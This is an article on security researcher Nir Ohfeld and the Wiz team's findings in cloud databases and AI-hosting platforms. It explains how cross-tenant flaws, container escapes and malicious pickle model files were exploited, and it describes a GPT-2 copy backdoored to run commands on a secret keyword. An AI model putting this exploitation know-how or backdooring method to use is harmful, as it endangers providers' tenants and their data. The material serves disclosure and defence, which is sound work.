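# Nir Ohfeld: security research on cloud services and AI infrastructure

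## Nir Ohfeld's career, collaborators and field

Nir Ohfeld is an Israeli security researcher at Wiz, a cloud security software company that has belonged to Google since March 2026. Ohfeld looks for flaws in the services that cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon rent to other companies. Ohfeld became known in August 2021 through ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, that exposed the databases of thousands of customers. Later targets include the NVIDIA software that runs many AI models and, in autumn 2026, programs that much of the web relies on.

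Many organisations run AI models on rented machines that often serve other customers too. The security of their prompts, training data and models then depends on a separation between customers that the provider built and the customer cannot inspect. Ohfeld and the rest of the Wiz research team have spent five years looking for flaws in that separation, first around databases and later around AI software.

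### From ChaosDB to head of vulnerability research

Ohfeld's documented career begins at Wiz, which was founded in 2020. The oldest post under Ohfeld's name on the company's website is the announcement of ChaosDB. Tzadik and Ohfeld (2021) presented the finding in *ChaosDB* at the security conference Black Hat Europe. Ohfeld's printed biography for the talk gave only a country, an employer and a speciality in web applications and "complex high-level systems". The 2022 biographies repeat it almost word for word. None of these biographies mentions an earlier job, and no work from before Wiz has turned up elsewhere.

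Microsoft placed Ohfeld third in its ranking of outside researchers who reported flaws to it in the third quarter of 2021, the quarter of ChaosDB. Ohfeld was listed as a senior security researcher at the RSA Conference in June 2022, but as "Security Researcher" in the Black Hat programme two months later. In May 2025 Ohfeld and a colleague, Shir Tamari, won $30,000 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers attack widely used products live. Childs (2025) reported for the organisers in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* that they used a previously unknown flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

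By that August Ohfeld was speaking to the press for the team. Gülen (2025), in *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software*, gave Ohfeld's title as Head of Vulnerability Research and relayed Ohfeld's advice to users of another NVIDIA product. It is less certain that Ohfeld still holds the title, because Wiz's team page lists Ohfeld under vulnerability research without giving ranks, and the author lines of the company's recent posts don't give them either. Ohfeld still works at Wiz, and Ohfeld and Schwartz (2026), in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX*, described two flaws in a very common web server on 18 November 2026.

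Google completed its purchase of Ohfeld's employer, Wiz, on 11 March 2026, a year after announcing it, but his job changed less than the company did. According to Google (2026), Wiz joined Google Cloud, kept its brand, and continued to support Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds. In Wiz's *It’s Official*, chief executive Assaf Rappaport promised customers the same and counted the research team's findings among the year's milestones.

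The researchers are in a slightly awkward position because Ohfeld's best-known findings concern Azure, which competes with Google, now the owner of Ohfeld's team. Neither announcement includes a rule for how a Google-owned team should handle flaws in a rival's product. In one case that spanned the sale, the team reported CosmosEscape, a second flaw in the Azure service affected by ChaosDB, in November 2025 and published it in July 2026. Microsoft contributed a cordial statement to the post, which is mildly reassuring, though Microsoft and the team had begun work on the case before Google took over.

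Wiz had a commercial interest in publicising security problems even before Google acquired it, because it sells protection against them. Most of the detailed accounts of Ohfeld's work come from Wiz. Microsoft, NVIDIA and F5, the company behind the NGINX web server, all released fixes, which is better evidence that the flaws were real.

### The team and its talks

Ohfeld usually shares credit for findings with other researchers, most often Sagi Tzadik. The two presented ChaosDB together and explained it in two podcasts, CyberWire's *Discovering ChaosDB, a critical vulnerability in the CosmosDB* (2021) and ForAllSecure's *Follow The Rabbit*. Tzadik works on web applications and network protocols, according to Black Hat's speaker profile *Sagi Tzadik*. Wiz also lists reverse engineering, which is working out how a program functions without its source code.

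Tamari came to Wiz from consulting for other security companies and was its head of research in August 2022. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak now seems to hold that job. The Cloud Security Alliance's profile *Ami Luttwak* lists Luttwak as both chief technology officer and head of Wiz Research, while Wiz lists Tamari among its vulnerability researchers. Tamari was still publishing there in October 2026, when Tzadik, Tamari, Ohfeld and Tomer Schwartz described flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, in *PHP2Shell*.

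Ohfeld shares credit for CosmosEscape with Tzadik, Noam Malron and three more vulnerability researchers, Ronen Shustin, Hillai Ben-Sasson and Yuval Avrahami. Black Hat's profile *Hillai Ben-Sasson* describes a field nearly the same as Ohfeld's. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik, without Ohfeld, gave the team's 2024 Black Hat talk on companies that host AI models.

The speakers at a talk are not always the people who made the finding, so it helps to keep the two lists apart. These are the main talks on the team's work that bear on Ohfeld's career:

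| Date | Event | Title | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 November 2021 | Black Hat Europe | ChaosDB: How We Hacked Databases of Thousands of Azure Customers | Tzadik, Ohfeld |
| 8 June 2022 | RSA Conference | The Cloud Gray Zone: Vulnerabilities Found in Azure Built-in VM Agents | Ohfeld, Tamari |
| 25 July 2022 | fwd:cloudsec | Cloudy With a Chance of Vulnerabilities | Tzadik, Ohfeld |
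| 25 July 2022 | fwd:cloudsec | Secret Agents: Demystifying (and Pwning) Cloud Middleware | Ohfeld, Rotem Lipowitch |
| 11 August 2022 | Black Hat USA | Pwning Cloud Vendors with Untraditional PostgreSQL Vulnerabilities | Tamari, Ohfeld |
| 6 August 2026 | Black Hat USA | One Key to Rule Them All: Taking Over a Flagship Cloud Service | Avrahami, Lior Maman |

The last talk was about CosmosEscape. Ohfeld contributed to the research, but Wiz announced Avrahami and Maman, a software engineer, as the speakers.

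Two of the 2022 talks were about what the team called cloud middleware, the helper programs that a provider installs on a customer's rented machine, often without the customer's knowledge. Wiz announced the RSA talk as a proposal for an open list of such programs, and w.media's *Cloud Middleware Use by Cloud Service Providers Poses Unseen Security Risk* (2022) confirms that Ohfeld and Tamari gave it. Seven weeks later, at fwd:cloudsec, Ohfeld and Lipowitch discussed who must keep the programs up to date. They wrote in their abstract (pretalx, *Nir Ohfeld*) that when Microsoft repaired one of these programs, customers at first had to update it themselves, even though they did not know it was on their machines. The other fwd:cloudsec talk was about research methods, from choosing a target to running code on a provider's service.

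### Public exercises and the Zeroday Cloud contest

Wiz also lists Ohfeld as an author on its announcements of five educational "capture the flag" events, in which players break into a purpose-built system and collect hidden strings of text as proof. The Big IAM Challenge covers the rules that decide who may do what in an Amazon cloud account. EKS Cluster Games and K8s LAN Party cover Kubernetes, the standard software for managing large numbers of packaged programs. In the Cloud Hunting Games, players investigate a break-in as defenders. Prompt Airlines covers flaws in AI.

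Zeroday Cloud was a contest held in London on 10 and 11 December 2025, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud as partners. In *Introducing zeroday.cloud*, another post on Ohfeld's author page, the Wiz team invited researchers to bring zero-days in the open-source software that clouds run on. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The organisers had $4.5 million to give away and paid out $320,000 for 11 working attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *$320,000 Paid Out at Zeroday.Cloud for Open Source Software Exploits*.

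Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) lists 13 attempts, 11 of them successful. Ten of the successes were against databases and Grafana, a program for monitoring systems, and one was against the Linux kernel. Both failures were in the AI category, where attacks on vLLM and Ollama, two programs for running open AI models, ran out of time. Two failed attempts are very little evidence that AI software is more secure, and at Pwn2Own Berlin seven months earlier, seven of the 28 new flaws had come from the AI category.

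### A rented database, and how someone else gets into it

A company that uses PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database program, can run it on a rented machine or pay a cloud provider for a managed service, in which the provider installs, runs and secures it. On the ForAllSecure podcast, Ohfeld described the difference as one of responsibility, since whoever runs the database must patch it. To manage the database, the provider adds monitoring and management software that the customer never sees. Ohfeld gave this extra software as a reason to study managed services, since there was likely to be more to find.

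The provider saves money by putting many customers, called tenants, on the same machines. The isolation boundary is the technical barrier that keeps each tenant's code and data separate from everyone else's. PostgreSQL did not come with a suitable one. In *Pwning Cloud Vendors with Untraditional PostgreSQL Vulnerabilities*, a talk given with Ohfeld, Tamari (2022) pointed out that such projects were not designed for tenants who distrust each other, so each provider has to modify them. The flaws the team found at several providers, including Google and Microsoft, were in those modifications. Wiz's *The cloud has an isolation problem* explains that PostgreSQL's own code was not at fault.

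Providers build the boundary mostly with virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel, the core that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. A container is a packaged program that runs apart from others but shares the host machine's kernel. Providers like containers because they start faster and need less memory. But one flaw in the shared kernel can undo the separation of every container on the host, whereas an intruder who controls a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the layer underneath it.

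Now let the attacker be a tenant too, with a small database on the same service and a credit card to pay for it. The attack usually goes in stages:

1. The attacker sends the database a request that it mishandles, so that it runs a program of the attacker's choosing. This is remote code execution, making someone else's computer run one's own code over a network.
2. That program starts with few rights. A second flaw gives it an administrator's rights, which is privilege escalation. Ohfeld called bugs of this kind "pretty common" and criticised defences that work only as long as nobody finds one.
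3. The attacker breaks out of the container and takes control of the host, a container escape, or else finds a password or an internal network route that leads past the boundary.
4. The attacker reads or changes the company's orders from an account that has nothing to do with the company. This is cross-tenant access.

In their talk on ChaosDB, Tzadik and Ohfeld said that "even a flawless environment is affected", meaning that a company could be affected without having made any mistake.

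The largest single prize at Zeroday Cloud, $40,000, went to a Linux kernel attack that allowed a container escape, and Wiz concluded that containers "shouldn't be the sole security barrier in multi-tenant environments". *CosmosEscape*, by a Wiz team that included Ohfeld, goes further and recommends at least one strong boundary around anything a tenant can run, with few, heavily audited points of contact. It also recommends that providers treat everything inside that boundary as hostile and therefore never store passwords there that grant broad access. This standard is demanding, and expensive for a service with thousands of small customers, but it doesn't rely on every bug having been found.

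A flaw found in software that people install themselves normally gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The two NGINX flaws of November 2026, CVE-2026-123633 and CVE-2026-123007, both score 9.2, which counts as critical. The score measures how bad an attack could be, not whether a given server is open to one. Both attacks require the web protocol HTTP/2 to be switched on.

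Flaws in managed services have mostly fallen outside the CVE system. Tzadik told ForAllSecure that cloud flaws did not usually get CVE numbers, which is why the team invents names like ChaosDB. The names are partly marketing, but they also give people a way to refer to flaws that have no number. Luttwak argued at RSA 2022 for a separate catalogue of cloud flaws, and Wiz now supports an open one.

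Researchers and software makers generally follow coordinated disclosure, under which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes once a repair is ready. Wiz reported the first NGINX flaw to F5 on 21 October 2026 and learned that another team had already reported it. F5 sent a patch for review on 10 November, received Wiz's report of the second flaw on 16 November, and released both repairs on 18 November, the day Ohfeld and Schwartz published. Waiting four weeks to publish seems about right, because five teams had found the two flaws independently and an attacker could have found them too.

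CosmosEscape stayed undisclosed for more than eight months. Microsoft blocked the way in within two days of the report and then rebuilt part of the service. Customers had nothing to install, which is how a managed service is supposed to work. With ChaosDB, Microsoft could fix the flaw, but only customers could replace the database keys it had exposed.

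## Flaws that exposed customers' databases on Azure

Those keys belonged to customers of Azure Cosmos DB, a managed database service that Microsoft launched in 2017. Each account has a primary key, a long string of characters that lets anyone who holds it read, change or delete everything in the account's databases. ChaosDB let an ordinary customer collect other customers' primary keys. Ohfeld and Tzadik found it while looking for something else.

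### A hunt for customers' mistakes

Wiz's product warns companies when they have set up a cloud service unsafely. Many of Wiz's customers used Cosmos DB, so the two researchers wanted to know how a customer could misconfigure it. Ohfeld said on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind* that they browsed every feature in the web interface and tried to build the least secure database possible.

One of the features was Jupyter Notebook, a web application in which people write code and see charts and results next to it. According to Tzadik and Ohfeld's announcement, Microsoft added it to Cosmos DB in 2019. From February 2021, Microsoft switched it on for every new account. An attacker usually has to find a flaw in a managed service before running code on the provider's machine, but notebooks let users run code there as part of the product. Ohfeld said that researchers could not see a feature like this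 and leave it alone.

Managed services were worth studying because of their popularity as well as their hidden management software. Ohfeld thought most companies preferred them, and Tzadik added that a flaw in one could affect many customers at once.

The two wanted more rights on the system mainly to answer questions such as whose machine the notebook was running on and whether other customers shared it. Ohfeld said they had no precise goal at each step, and Tzadik estimated that the search took about a week. Ohfeld expected them to find a privilege escalation flaw if they put in enough effort. Tzadik thought a recently published flaw would also have worked if they had used it before Microsoft installed the patch.

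### ChaosDB step by step

The notebook ran in a container, with a separate background process to run the user's code in each language. Python, the default language, ran under an account with few rights, but the process for C#, which users could also choose, had full administrator rights "for some unknown reason", Ohfeld and Tzadik wrote in Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*.

As administrators of the container, Ohfeld and Tzadik could read its firewall rules, which list the network addresses that programs inside must not contact. The rules blocked an internal network and two Azure services that give a machine information about itself, so the researchers could see which addresses were most worth investigating. The developers had put the rules inside the container, where its administrator could delete them, and the researchers did so. They recommended enforcing such rules from outside, where an attacker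 with full rights in the container could not remove them.

One of the Azure services returned details of a Windows machine in an account the researchers did not own. They were working inside a Linux container, so the details had to be about the host running it. The other service, WireServer, supplies settings to the helper programs that Microsoft installs on rented machines, along with certificates for decrypting the secret parts of those settings. A certificate is a kind of digital identity card, and anyone with its private key can pass as its owner.

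Google searches turned up nothing about the format of WireServer's reply, and the public source code of the Linux helper program contained no reference to it either. Since the host ran Windows, the two researchers reverse-engineered the Windows version, found the code that reads the format and reused it. They expected at most two certificates but got 25, each with its private key.

Ohfeld compared this to having lots of keys and no idea where the doors were. The researchers then found that the settings of another helper program listed one of the certificates next to a web address. The address belonged to Service Fabric, Microsoft's system for running containers across many machines and roughly its counterpart to Kubernetes. The certificate let them in, and when they requested a list of running applications, it included more than 500 Cosmos DB instances in that region, some of them belonging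 to other customers.

The list included each database's primary key in encrypted form. The researchers tried their certificates on the encrypted keys until one worked. Microsoft had used the same certificate for every tenant in the cluster, though the researchers had assumed it would decrypt only their own account's secrets. They could then log in to another tenant's database with its name and decrypted key.

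They could also decrypt the passwords to customers' notebooks and to the storage that held those notebooks. Tzadik pointed out that an attacker could alter a saved notebook and wait for its owner to open it. The owner's account would then change the data, making the attack extremely hard to trace.

Ohfeld and Tzadik then tried the Service Fabric certificate from outside, and more than 100 Service Fabric systems on Microsoft's public addresses accepted it. According to Ohfeld, most of these managed Cosmos DB, and some belonged to other services they had no time to explore. Wiz later acknowledged, in an account quoted by Security Affairs, that it had left this finding out of its August announcement. An attacker who had copied the certificate no longer needed the notebook, so Microsoft had to revoke the certificates as well as close the notebook feature.

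The researchers bypassed the isolation boundary without breaking out of the container, using a network route and credentials that should have been out of reach. The worst mistake was probably sharing one decryption certificate among tenants. If each tenant had had a separate one, the same route would have given the researchers only a list of databases they could not open.

Wiz's timeline for August 2021 runs as follows:

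| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 August | Ohfeld and Tzadik first gain access to other customers' accounts |
| 11 August | Wiz confirms that some of its own customers are among them |
| 12 August | Wiz reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 14 August | Wiz sees that Microsoft has switched off the notebook feature |
| 16 August | Microsoft confirms the report, and some of the certificates and passwords stop working |
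| 17 August | Microsoft awards a bounty of $40,000 |
| 23 August | Microsoft confirms that the flaw affected several thousand customers |
| 25 August | Wiz publishes |

*Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) from CERT-EU, the computer security team for the EU's institutions, dates the announcement to 26 August. Time zones may explain the difference.

### The dispute over whom to warn

Ohfeld and Tzadik praised Microsoft's speed. The bounty was the highest Azure then offered, and Ohfeld told ForAllSecure that no company had ever paid them faster. Tzadik called the whole response the best they had received from anyone. They did complain about which customers got a warning.

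Switching off the notebook did not make the leaked keys unusable. Microsoft could not replace them itself without breaking the programs into which customers had copied them, so it emailed customers and asked them to create new ones. It contacted about 3,300 customers, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'*, while Tzadik and Ohfeld put the share at over 30% of Cosmos DB customers. If both figures are right, the service had fewer than 11,000 customers, and Microsoft did not contact most of them.

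Microsoft had written only to customers "whose keys may have been affected during the researcher activity", which lasted about a week. Ohfeld thought it should have written to everyone who might be at risk, because nobody could be sure that an attacker hadn't found the flaw earlier. Tzadik and Ohfeld had given fuller reasons in their announcement. The flaw had been open for at least several months, possibly years. Every account created since February 2021 had started with the notebook on, and Microsoft switched it off after three days if the customer didn't use it. An attacker could have taken the primary key during those three days and still have been using it in August, even if the customer had never opened a notebook.

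Microsoft stated in its *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that its investigation indicated no third parties or researchers had accessed customer data through the flaw. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Microsoft also told customers it had no evidence that the flaw had been exploited.

Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the company could search its own logs and Wiz could not. But Tzadik's example of the altered notebook shows how an intrusion could look like a customer's own work. A wider warning would also have made work for customers. Tzadik noted that a company may have put its key into many programs, some of them running on another provider's cloud, and has to find every copy. Even so, Ohfeld's position seems stronger, because customers needed to know about the risk to decide for themselves whether it justified the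 work.

### From OMIGOD to CodeBreach

A month after ChaosDB, in September 2021, Ohfeld described OMIGOD, a group of four flaws in Open Management Infrastructure (OMI). OMI is a helper program that Microsoft put on customers' rented Linux machines, often when they turned on an ordinary feature such as log collection. The worst flaw was simple to exploit. If someone sent OMI a command with no login details, OMI ran it with full administrator rights, so a stranger could take over any machine where OMI accepted connections from the internet. Unlike ChaosDB, which involved tenants who shared a service, OMIGOD could expose a company that rented a virtual machine for itself alone and configured it carefully, because the provider had added the vulnerable program.

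The team's PostgreSQL work began with ExtraReplica, which Wiz published in April 2022. Ohfeld, Tzadik, Tamari and Shustin first used a flaw in Microsoft's modifications to run code on their own Azure database server. Each customer had a separate server, but the researchers could connect from theirs to the others over an internal network. Those servers accepted a certificate as proof that a visitor was Microsoft's own copying service. The check on the certificate's name ignored anything after the expected text, so the researchers could pass it with a genuine certificate for a web address they owned. Wiz researchers later got into the PostgreSQL services of IBM and Alibaba, where they again used passwords left within reach of the database to get much further than the first flaw allowed.

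IngressNightmare (2025), by Ohfeld, Shustin, Tzadik and Ben-Sasson, describes a set of flaws in a widely used program that directs web traffic into Kubernetes clusters. The flaws could let an attacker without a password obtain every secret stored in a cluster. In CodeBreach (2026), Avrahami and Ohfeld found that an incomplete filter on who could start Amazon's automated software builds left several of the company's public code repositories open to takeover. One of these repositories contains code that runs in the web console that Amazon's cloud customers use.

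### CosmosEscape

Wiz's researchers got into Cosmos DB again in November 2025, this time through a query language. Avrahami and Maman wrote up the work for a team that included Ohfeld.

Cosmos DB accepts queries in several languages, including Gremlin, which suits data about relationships, such as who knows whom. While running Gremlin queries, the researchers got an error message from .NET, Microsoft's programming framework. Most open-source Gremlin software runs on Java, so Microsoft had probably built its own. Gremlin software often turns each query into a small program and runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to allow only database operations. Wiz explained that Microsoft's version looked like a promising target because such sandboxes have a poor security record.

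Microsoft's sandbox was vulnerable because it did not fully restrict reflection, a .NET feature that lets a running program look up and use other parts of the software by name. The team used only queries to their own database, with some help from an early version of Wiz's AI researcher, Atlas. They learned to read and write files on Microsoft's machine and finally to run any code. Wiz withheld the full query until the Black Hat talk a week after publication. In the talk's abstract, Wiz did not name Microsoft but promised to show the whole path from the sandbox to "complete admin access" and share lessons on designing shared services.

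The researchers were now on the DB Gateway, a shared service that runs queries for many tenants. The databases were elsewhere, and the gateway, like any other client, needed an account's primary key to open one. It obtained the primary key with a signing key, a secret used to prove that a request is genuine. The team used credentials on the gateway's machines to find the signing key.

That key, which Wiz called the Cosmos Master Key, worked for every customer, in every region and with every query language, through addresses that anyone on the internet could reach. It also opened the Config Store, a directory of all the accounts in a region, because Microsoft kept the directory in a Cosmos DB database too. An attacker could have looked up a particular company and then opened its databases.

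Companies that had closed their databases to the public internet were no safer, because the gateway enforced that restriction. Microsoft was exposed in the same way, because Teams, the AI assistant Copilot and Entra ID, which handles logins to Microsoft's cloud, all store data in Cosmos DB.

Microsoft acknowledged the report on the day it arrived, 20 November 2025, and blocked the Gremlin route two days later. It did not finish removing the master key until July 2026. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) says this work took six months, but the dates it gives make it closer to eight. InfoQ cites a commenter's plausible explanation that the gateway used the key to fetch each account's primary key before passing on a request, so Microsoft had to rebuild how the whole service handles credentials. It had to do this while its own products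 and thousands of customers kept using the database.

Until then, the block on Gremlin closed only the known route onto the gateway. Anyone who found another could presumably have reached the same key, which is a fair reason for Wiz to have kept quiet until July.

In Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), Vaisha Bernard of the Dutch company Eye Security said that a hacker who had found the flaw first could have done "some pretty serious damage". Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSPI agreed that it was bad, but said researchers find such flaws in cloud services from time to time.

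### What changed between 2021 and 2026

ChaosDB and CosmosEscape both started from a feature that Cosmos DB offered to ordinary customers, a notebook in ChaosDB and a query language in CosmosEscape. The researchers got past the restrictions on that feature and reached machines that Microsoft ran with Service Fabric. The more serious flaw was that code controlled by one tenant could then reach a secret that was valid for other tenants. Microsoft had seen the danger of using a single certificate for everybody in 2021, which makes the master key hard to excuse. The key may have remained because replacing it required a long redesign, and companies are reluctant to do that kind of work until someone forces them.

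The second flaw had a wider reach. Ohfeld and Tzadik had a list of the databases in one regional cluster. Their announcement described a hypothetical attacker repeating the process in more than 30 regions, whereas the master key worked in all of them at once.

Microsoft asked thousands of customers to replace their primary keys in 2021, but asked nothing of customers in 2026. It told reporters that the problem was "fully addressed" and that it had found "no evidence of customer impact based on our investigations", as Claims Journal reported. Much depends on whether those investigations were right, because removing the master key stops anyone from fetching more primary keys with it but does not by itself cancel one that an intruder had already copied. Ohfeld's argument about ChaosDB, that someone might have been there earlier, applies at least as strongly here.

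InfoQ points out that neither company has said when the vulnerable software and the route to the signing key went into service, or what period Microsoft's search of the access logs covered. Without those dates, outsiders cannot judge how much the search could have missed. Microsoft was more exact about a separate flaw that the security company Orca found in the Cosmos DB notebooks in 2022. Microsoft (2022) said that the bug appeared on 12 August, and that the company finished repairing it on 6 October and searched the logs for the whole period in between. That flaw was far harder to exploit, because the notebooks were by then temporary workspaces that lasted an hour at most, and an attacker would have had to guess a long random identifier within that time.

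## Flaws in the platforms and software that run AI models

AI-as-a-service platforms store or run customers' AI models on shared machines. Like the notebooks in Cosmos DB, they let customers run their own code on the provider's machines. Many model files contain program code as well as numbers, and that code runs when the platform loads the model. A platform that accepts models from anyone therefore runs strangers' programs, and its security depends on the isolation boundary around them.

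In 2024 Wiz published reports on three services that run AI models: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Its researchers ran their own code on each by using the service more or less as intended, then found a way past the boundary meant to contain that code.

### Hugging Face and the pickle format

Hugging Face runs a popular public library of AI models, where people can download models, upload their own and try them out in a browser. When someone tried out a model, a service called the Inference API ran it on Hugging Face's machines.

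Many of the models were pickle files, a format built into the Python programming language for saving part of a running program. Python restores what was saved by following instructions in the file, and whoever made the file can add an instruction to run any program. Python's developers warn about this in the documentation. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and put warnings on suspicious ones, but Wiz found that the service would still run a model it had marked as dangerous.

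The researchers copied GPT-2, an old language model from OpenAI, and changed it so that loading it also ran their own program. They uploaded it as a private model, asked it a question and gained control of the container it ran in. For convenience, they then made a version that carried out commands when it received a secret keyword and otherwise answered normally, so a user who didn't know the keyword would have noticed nothing odd.

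The container was part of a Kubernetes cluster hosted on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's rented machines have an internal information service much like the one that supplied the certificates in ChaosDB. From inside their container, the researchers could get the identity of the underlying machine from this service, and that machine had more rights in the cluster than they did. They also needed the cluster's name, which they found in a label on the machines. With that identity they could read secrets stored in the cluster, and Wiz warned that such secrets often give access to other customers' data. The weakness was a common default setting, and Wiz had already built a level of its EKS Cluster Games around it.

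The team found a second route, through Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts small AI applications. The user supplies instructions, and Hugging Face follows them to build and run a container. The running container was well isolated. But the instructions can also include commands that run during the build, and the build machine was connected to an internal store of finished containers. The researchers could overwrite other customers' applications in that store. An attacker could have replaced a customer's application with an altered copy and waited for Hugging Face to run it.

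Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues related to the exploit and had more strictly separated the areas where models run. It had also started using Wiz's product to look for weaknesses in its systems, so Wiz's research report was about one of its own customers.

The company considered banning pickle files but held off because so many people still used them, often for low-stakes tests. It kept the scans and warnings, promoted a safer format called Safetensors, which one of its developers had created, and complained that large technology and security firms had done little to help. This seems a reasonable compromise for a library, as long as the machines that run the files treat every one as hostile. Scanning alone would be a weak defence, since an attacker can keep changing a file until the scanner misses it.

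Pickle files were still a security risk in 2026. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google's AI platform. The software put uploads in a storage area with a predictable default name and did not check who owned that area. An attacker using a separate Google account could therefore hijack the upload, poison the model and run code on the machines serving it. Google has fixed the flaw. Hugging Face's advice to use only models from trusted sources would not have prevented this attack, because the victim was uploading their own model.

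### Replicate and SAP AI Core

Replicate's customers upload models packaged as containers, so the researchers uploaded a container with their own code inside. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, this container had no credentials for the cluster and no easy way onto the host. But it shared a network with another container, and the researchers could read that container's unencrypted traffic to a server running Redis, a database often used for short-lived data. The server held a queue of requests to AI models from many customers.

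The researchers had no password for the queue, but the neighbour had already logged in, so they injected their own commands into its open connection. To avoid touching anyone else's data, they tested this on a request from a second account of their own. They changed the address that Replicate notified about the request, and their server then received both the prompt and the model's answer. They could also alter the answer, which may be worse than reading it, since a user can hardly tell an altered answer from a poor one. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly. Wiz said no customer data was compromised.

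SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models on the systems of SAP, a German business software company. Companies often keep their training data in other clouds, so the service stores their access keys for those clouds. The researchers wanted to know whether one customer could access another's keys.

A filter beside each customer's container kept it off SAP's internal network. SAP stopped customers from running programs as an administrator, but Wiz's *SAPwned* explains that they could run them under any other user account, including the filter's own, whose traffic the filter did not restrict. Several services behind the filter required no password. One held training data and code in folders sorted by customer. Another, a tool for installing software, let the researchers become administrators of the whole cluster and read customers' keys to Amazon, Microsoft and other clouds. A break-in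 at the AI service could therefore have spread to systems unrelated to AI.

SAP released a first fix on 16 February 2024, and Wiz bypassed it twelve days later using two more flaws. SecurityWeek reported that SAP had patched all five flaws by 15 May. SAP's main mistake was to trust everything on its internal network, so one gap in the filter exposed all of it. In Wiz's view, the same gap would have been a minor incident if the services behind the filter had required passwords.

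### Who did the 2024 work

It is unclear how much of this work was Ohfeld's. Wiz's posts on Hugging Face and SAP both end with a list of team members, with Ohfeld third. The others listed are Tzadik, Tamari, Shustin and Ben-Sasson. The Replicate post has no such list, but Montalbano, writing for the security news site Dark Reading, said Tamari and Tzadik wrote it. CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* quotes only Tamari.

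Wiz doesn't include its posts on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP on Ohfeld's author page. The first two are on Tzadik's page, and the third is on Ben-Sasson's. The team lists at the end of posts are weak evidence of who found what, because they only introduce the members. The list under the NVIDIAScape post, for example, omits Tamari, who shares the official credit for that flaw. The 2024 findings are best attributed to the team. Ohfeld was a member, but his part in them is unclear.

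### NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

The work on AI platforms led the team to NVIDIA. Most large models run on NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many calculations at once, and the researchers had seen platforms where several customers shared one GPU. They wondered whether the shared chip could leak one customer's prompts or models to another. While investigating, they came across the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Wiz recounted that they set the GPU question aside because the toolkit offered so many possible ways to escape a container.

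A container is supposed to be isolated from the host, but an AI program inside it needs the host's GPU. The toolkit provides that access. As a container starts, the toolkit runs on the host with full administrator rights and attaches the devices and files the program will need. At that point, some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force, and the toolkit is working with files that a stranger may have prepared.

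The first flaw the team found in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, came from a short delay between checking certain files in the container and attaching them. According to Wiz, an attacker could arrange the files so that attaching the first one changed what the second one pointed to. The toolkit then attached the host's entire file system to the container. The attacker could only read the host's files, but could still use the host's controls for starting containers to start one with full rights.

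Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. NVIDIA later noticed that the fix was incomplete and issued another, for CVE-2025-23359. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google system that isolates containers more strongly, although the final step needed some adjustment there. In the talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ohfeld's colleagues Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) described using the flaw against Replicate and another cloud provider, DigitalOcean.

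### NVIDIAScape

In 2025 Ohfeld and Tamari found a simpler way to abuse the same startup process. The flaw was in how one of the toolkit's setup steps got its settings. It is tracked as CVE-2025-23266, and Wiz named it NVIDIAScape.

Linux programs read named settings called environment variables when they start. A container image, the package from which a container starts, can set these variables for the programs inside. The setup step ran on the host, outside the container, but it also inherited the container's variables. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that such steps inherit them unless a developer prevents it.

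A well-known Linux setting makes a program load an extra file of code before it does anything else. An attacker could put that setting in the image, along with a file of hostile code. The setup step used the container's file system as its working folder, so it loaded the hostile file and ran the code with full rights on the host. The attacker could then read or change the data and models of every other customer on that machine. Apart from the hostile file, the attack needed only three lines of instructions for building the image.

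Ohfeld and Tamari used the flaw to win their $30,000 at Pwn2Own Berlin on 17 May 2025, the last day of the contest. It was the first Pwn2Own with an AI category, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reports that $140,000 of the $1,078,750 in prizes was for AI software. The organisers' formal notice, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), credits only Ohfeld and Tamari. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz explained the attack two days later.

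NVIDIA gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0, the lowest that counts as critical. Wiz looked at more than 100,000 public cloud environments and estimated that about 37% could be vulnerable, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. An attacker could exploit the flaw only after getting a container onto the machine, either as a paying customer or by tricking someone into running a harmful image. A company that runs only its own containers was therefore in much less danger than a platform that runs anyone's, so Wiz advised first patching the machines that run untrusted images.

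The toolkit has remained a target. The Pwn2Own organisers gave NVIDIA products their own category in 2026, and a researcher from IBM won $50,000 by breaking the toolkit with a single flaw (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Another team tried but ran out of time. In July 2026 NVIDIA fixed a further flaw, which Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260* rates at 8.5. Like the 2024 flaw, it was a gap between checking something and using it. Updating the toolkit is necessary, but so many flaws in one program support Wiz's advice not to rely on containers alone.

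### The Triton chain

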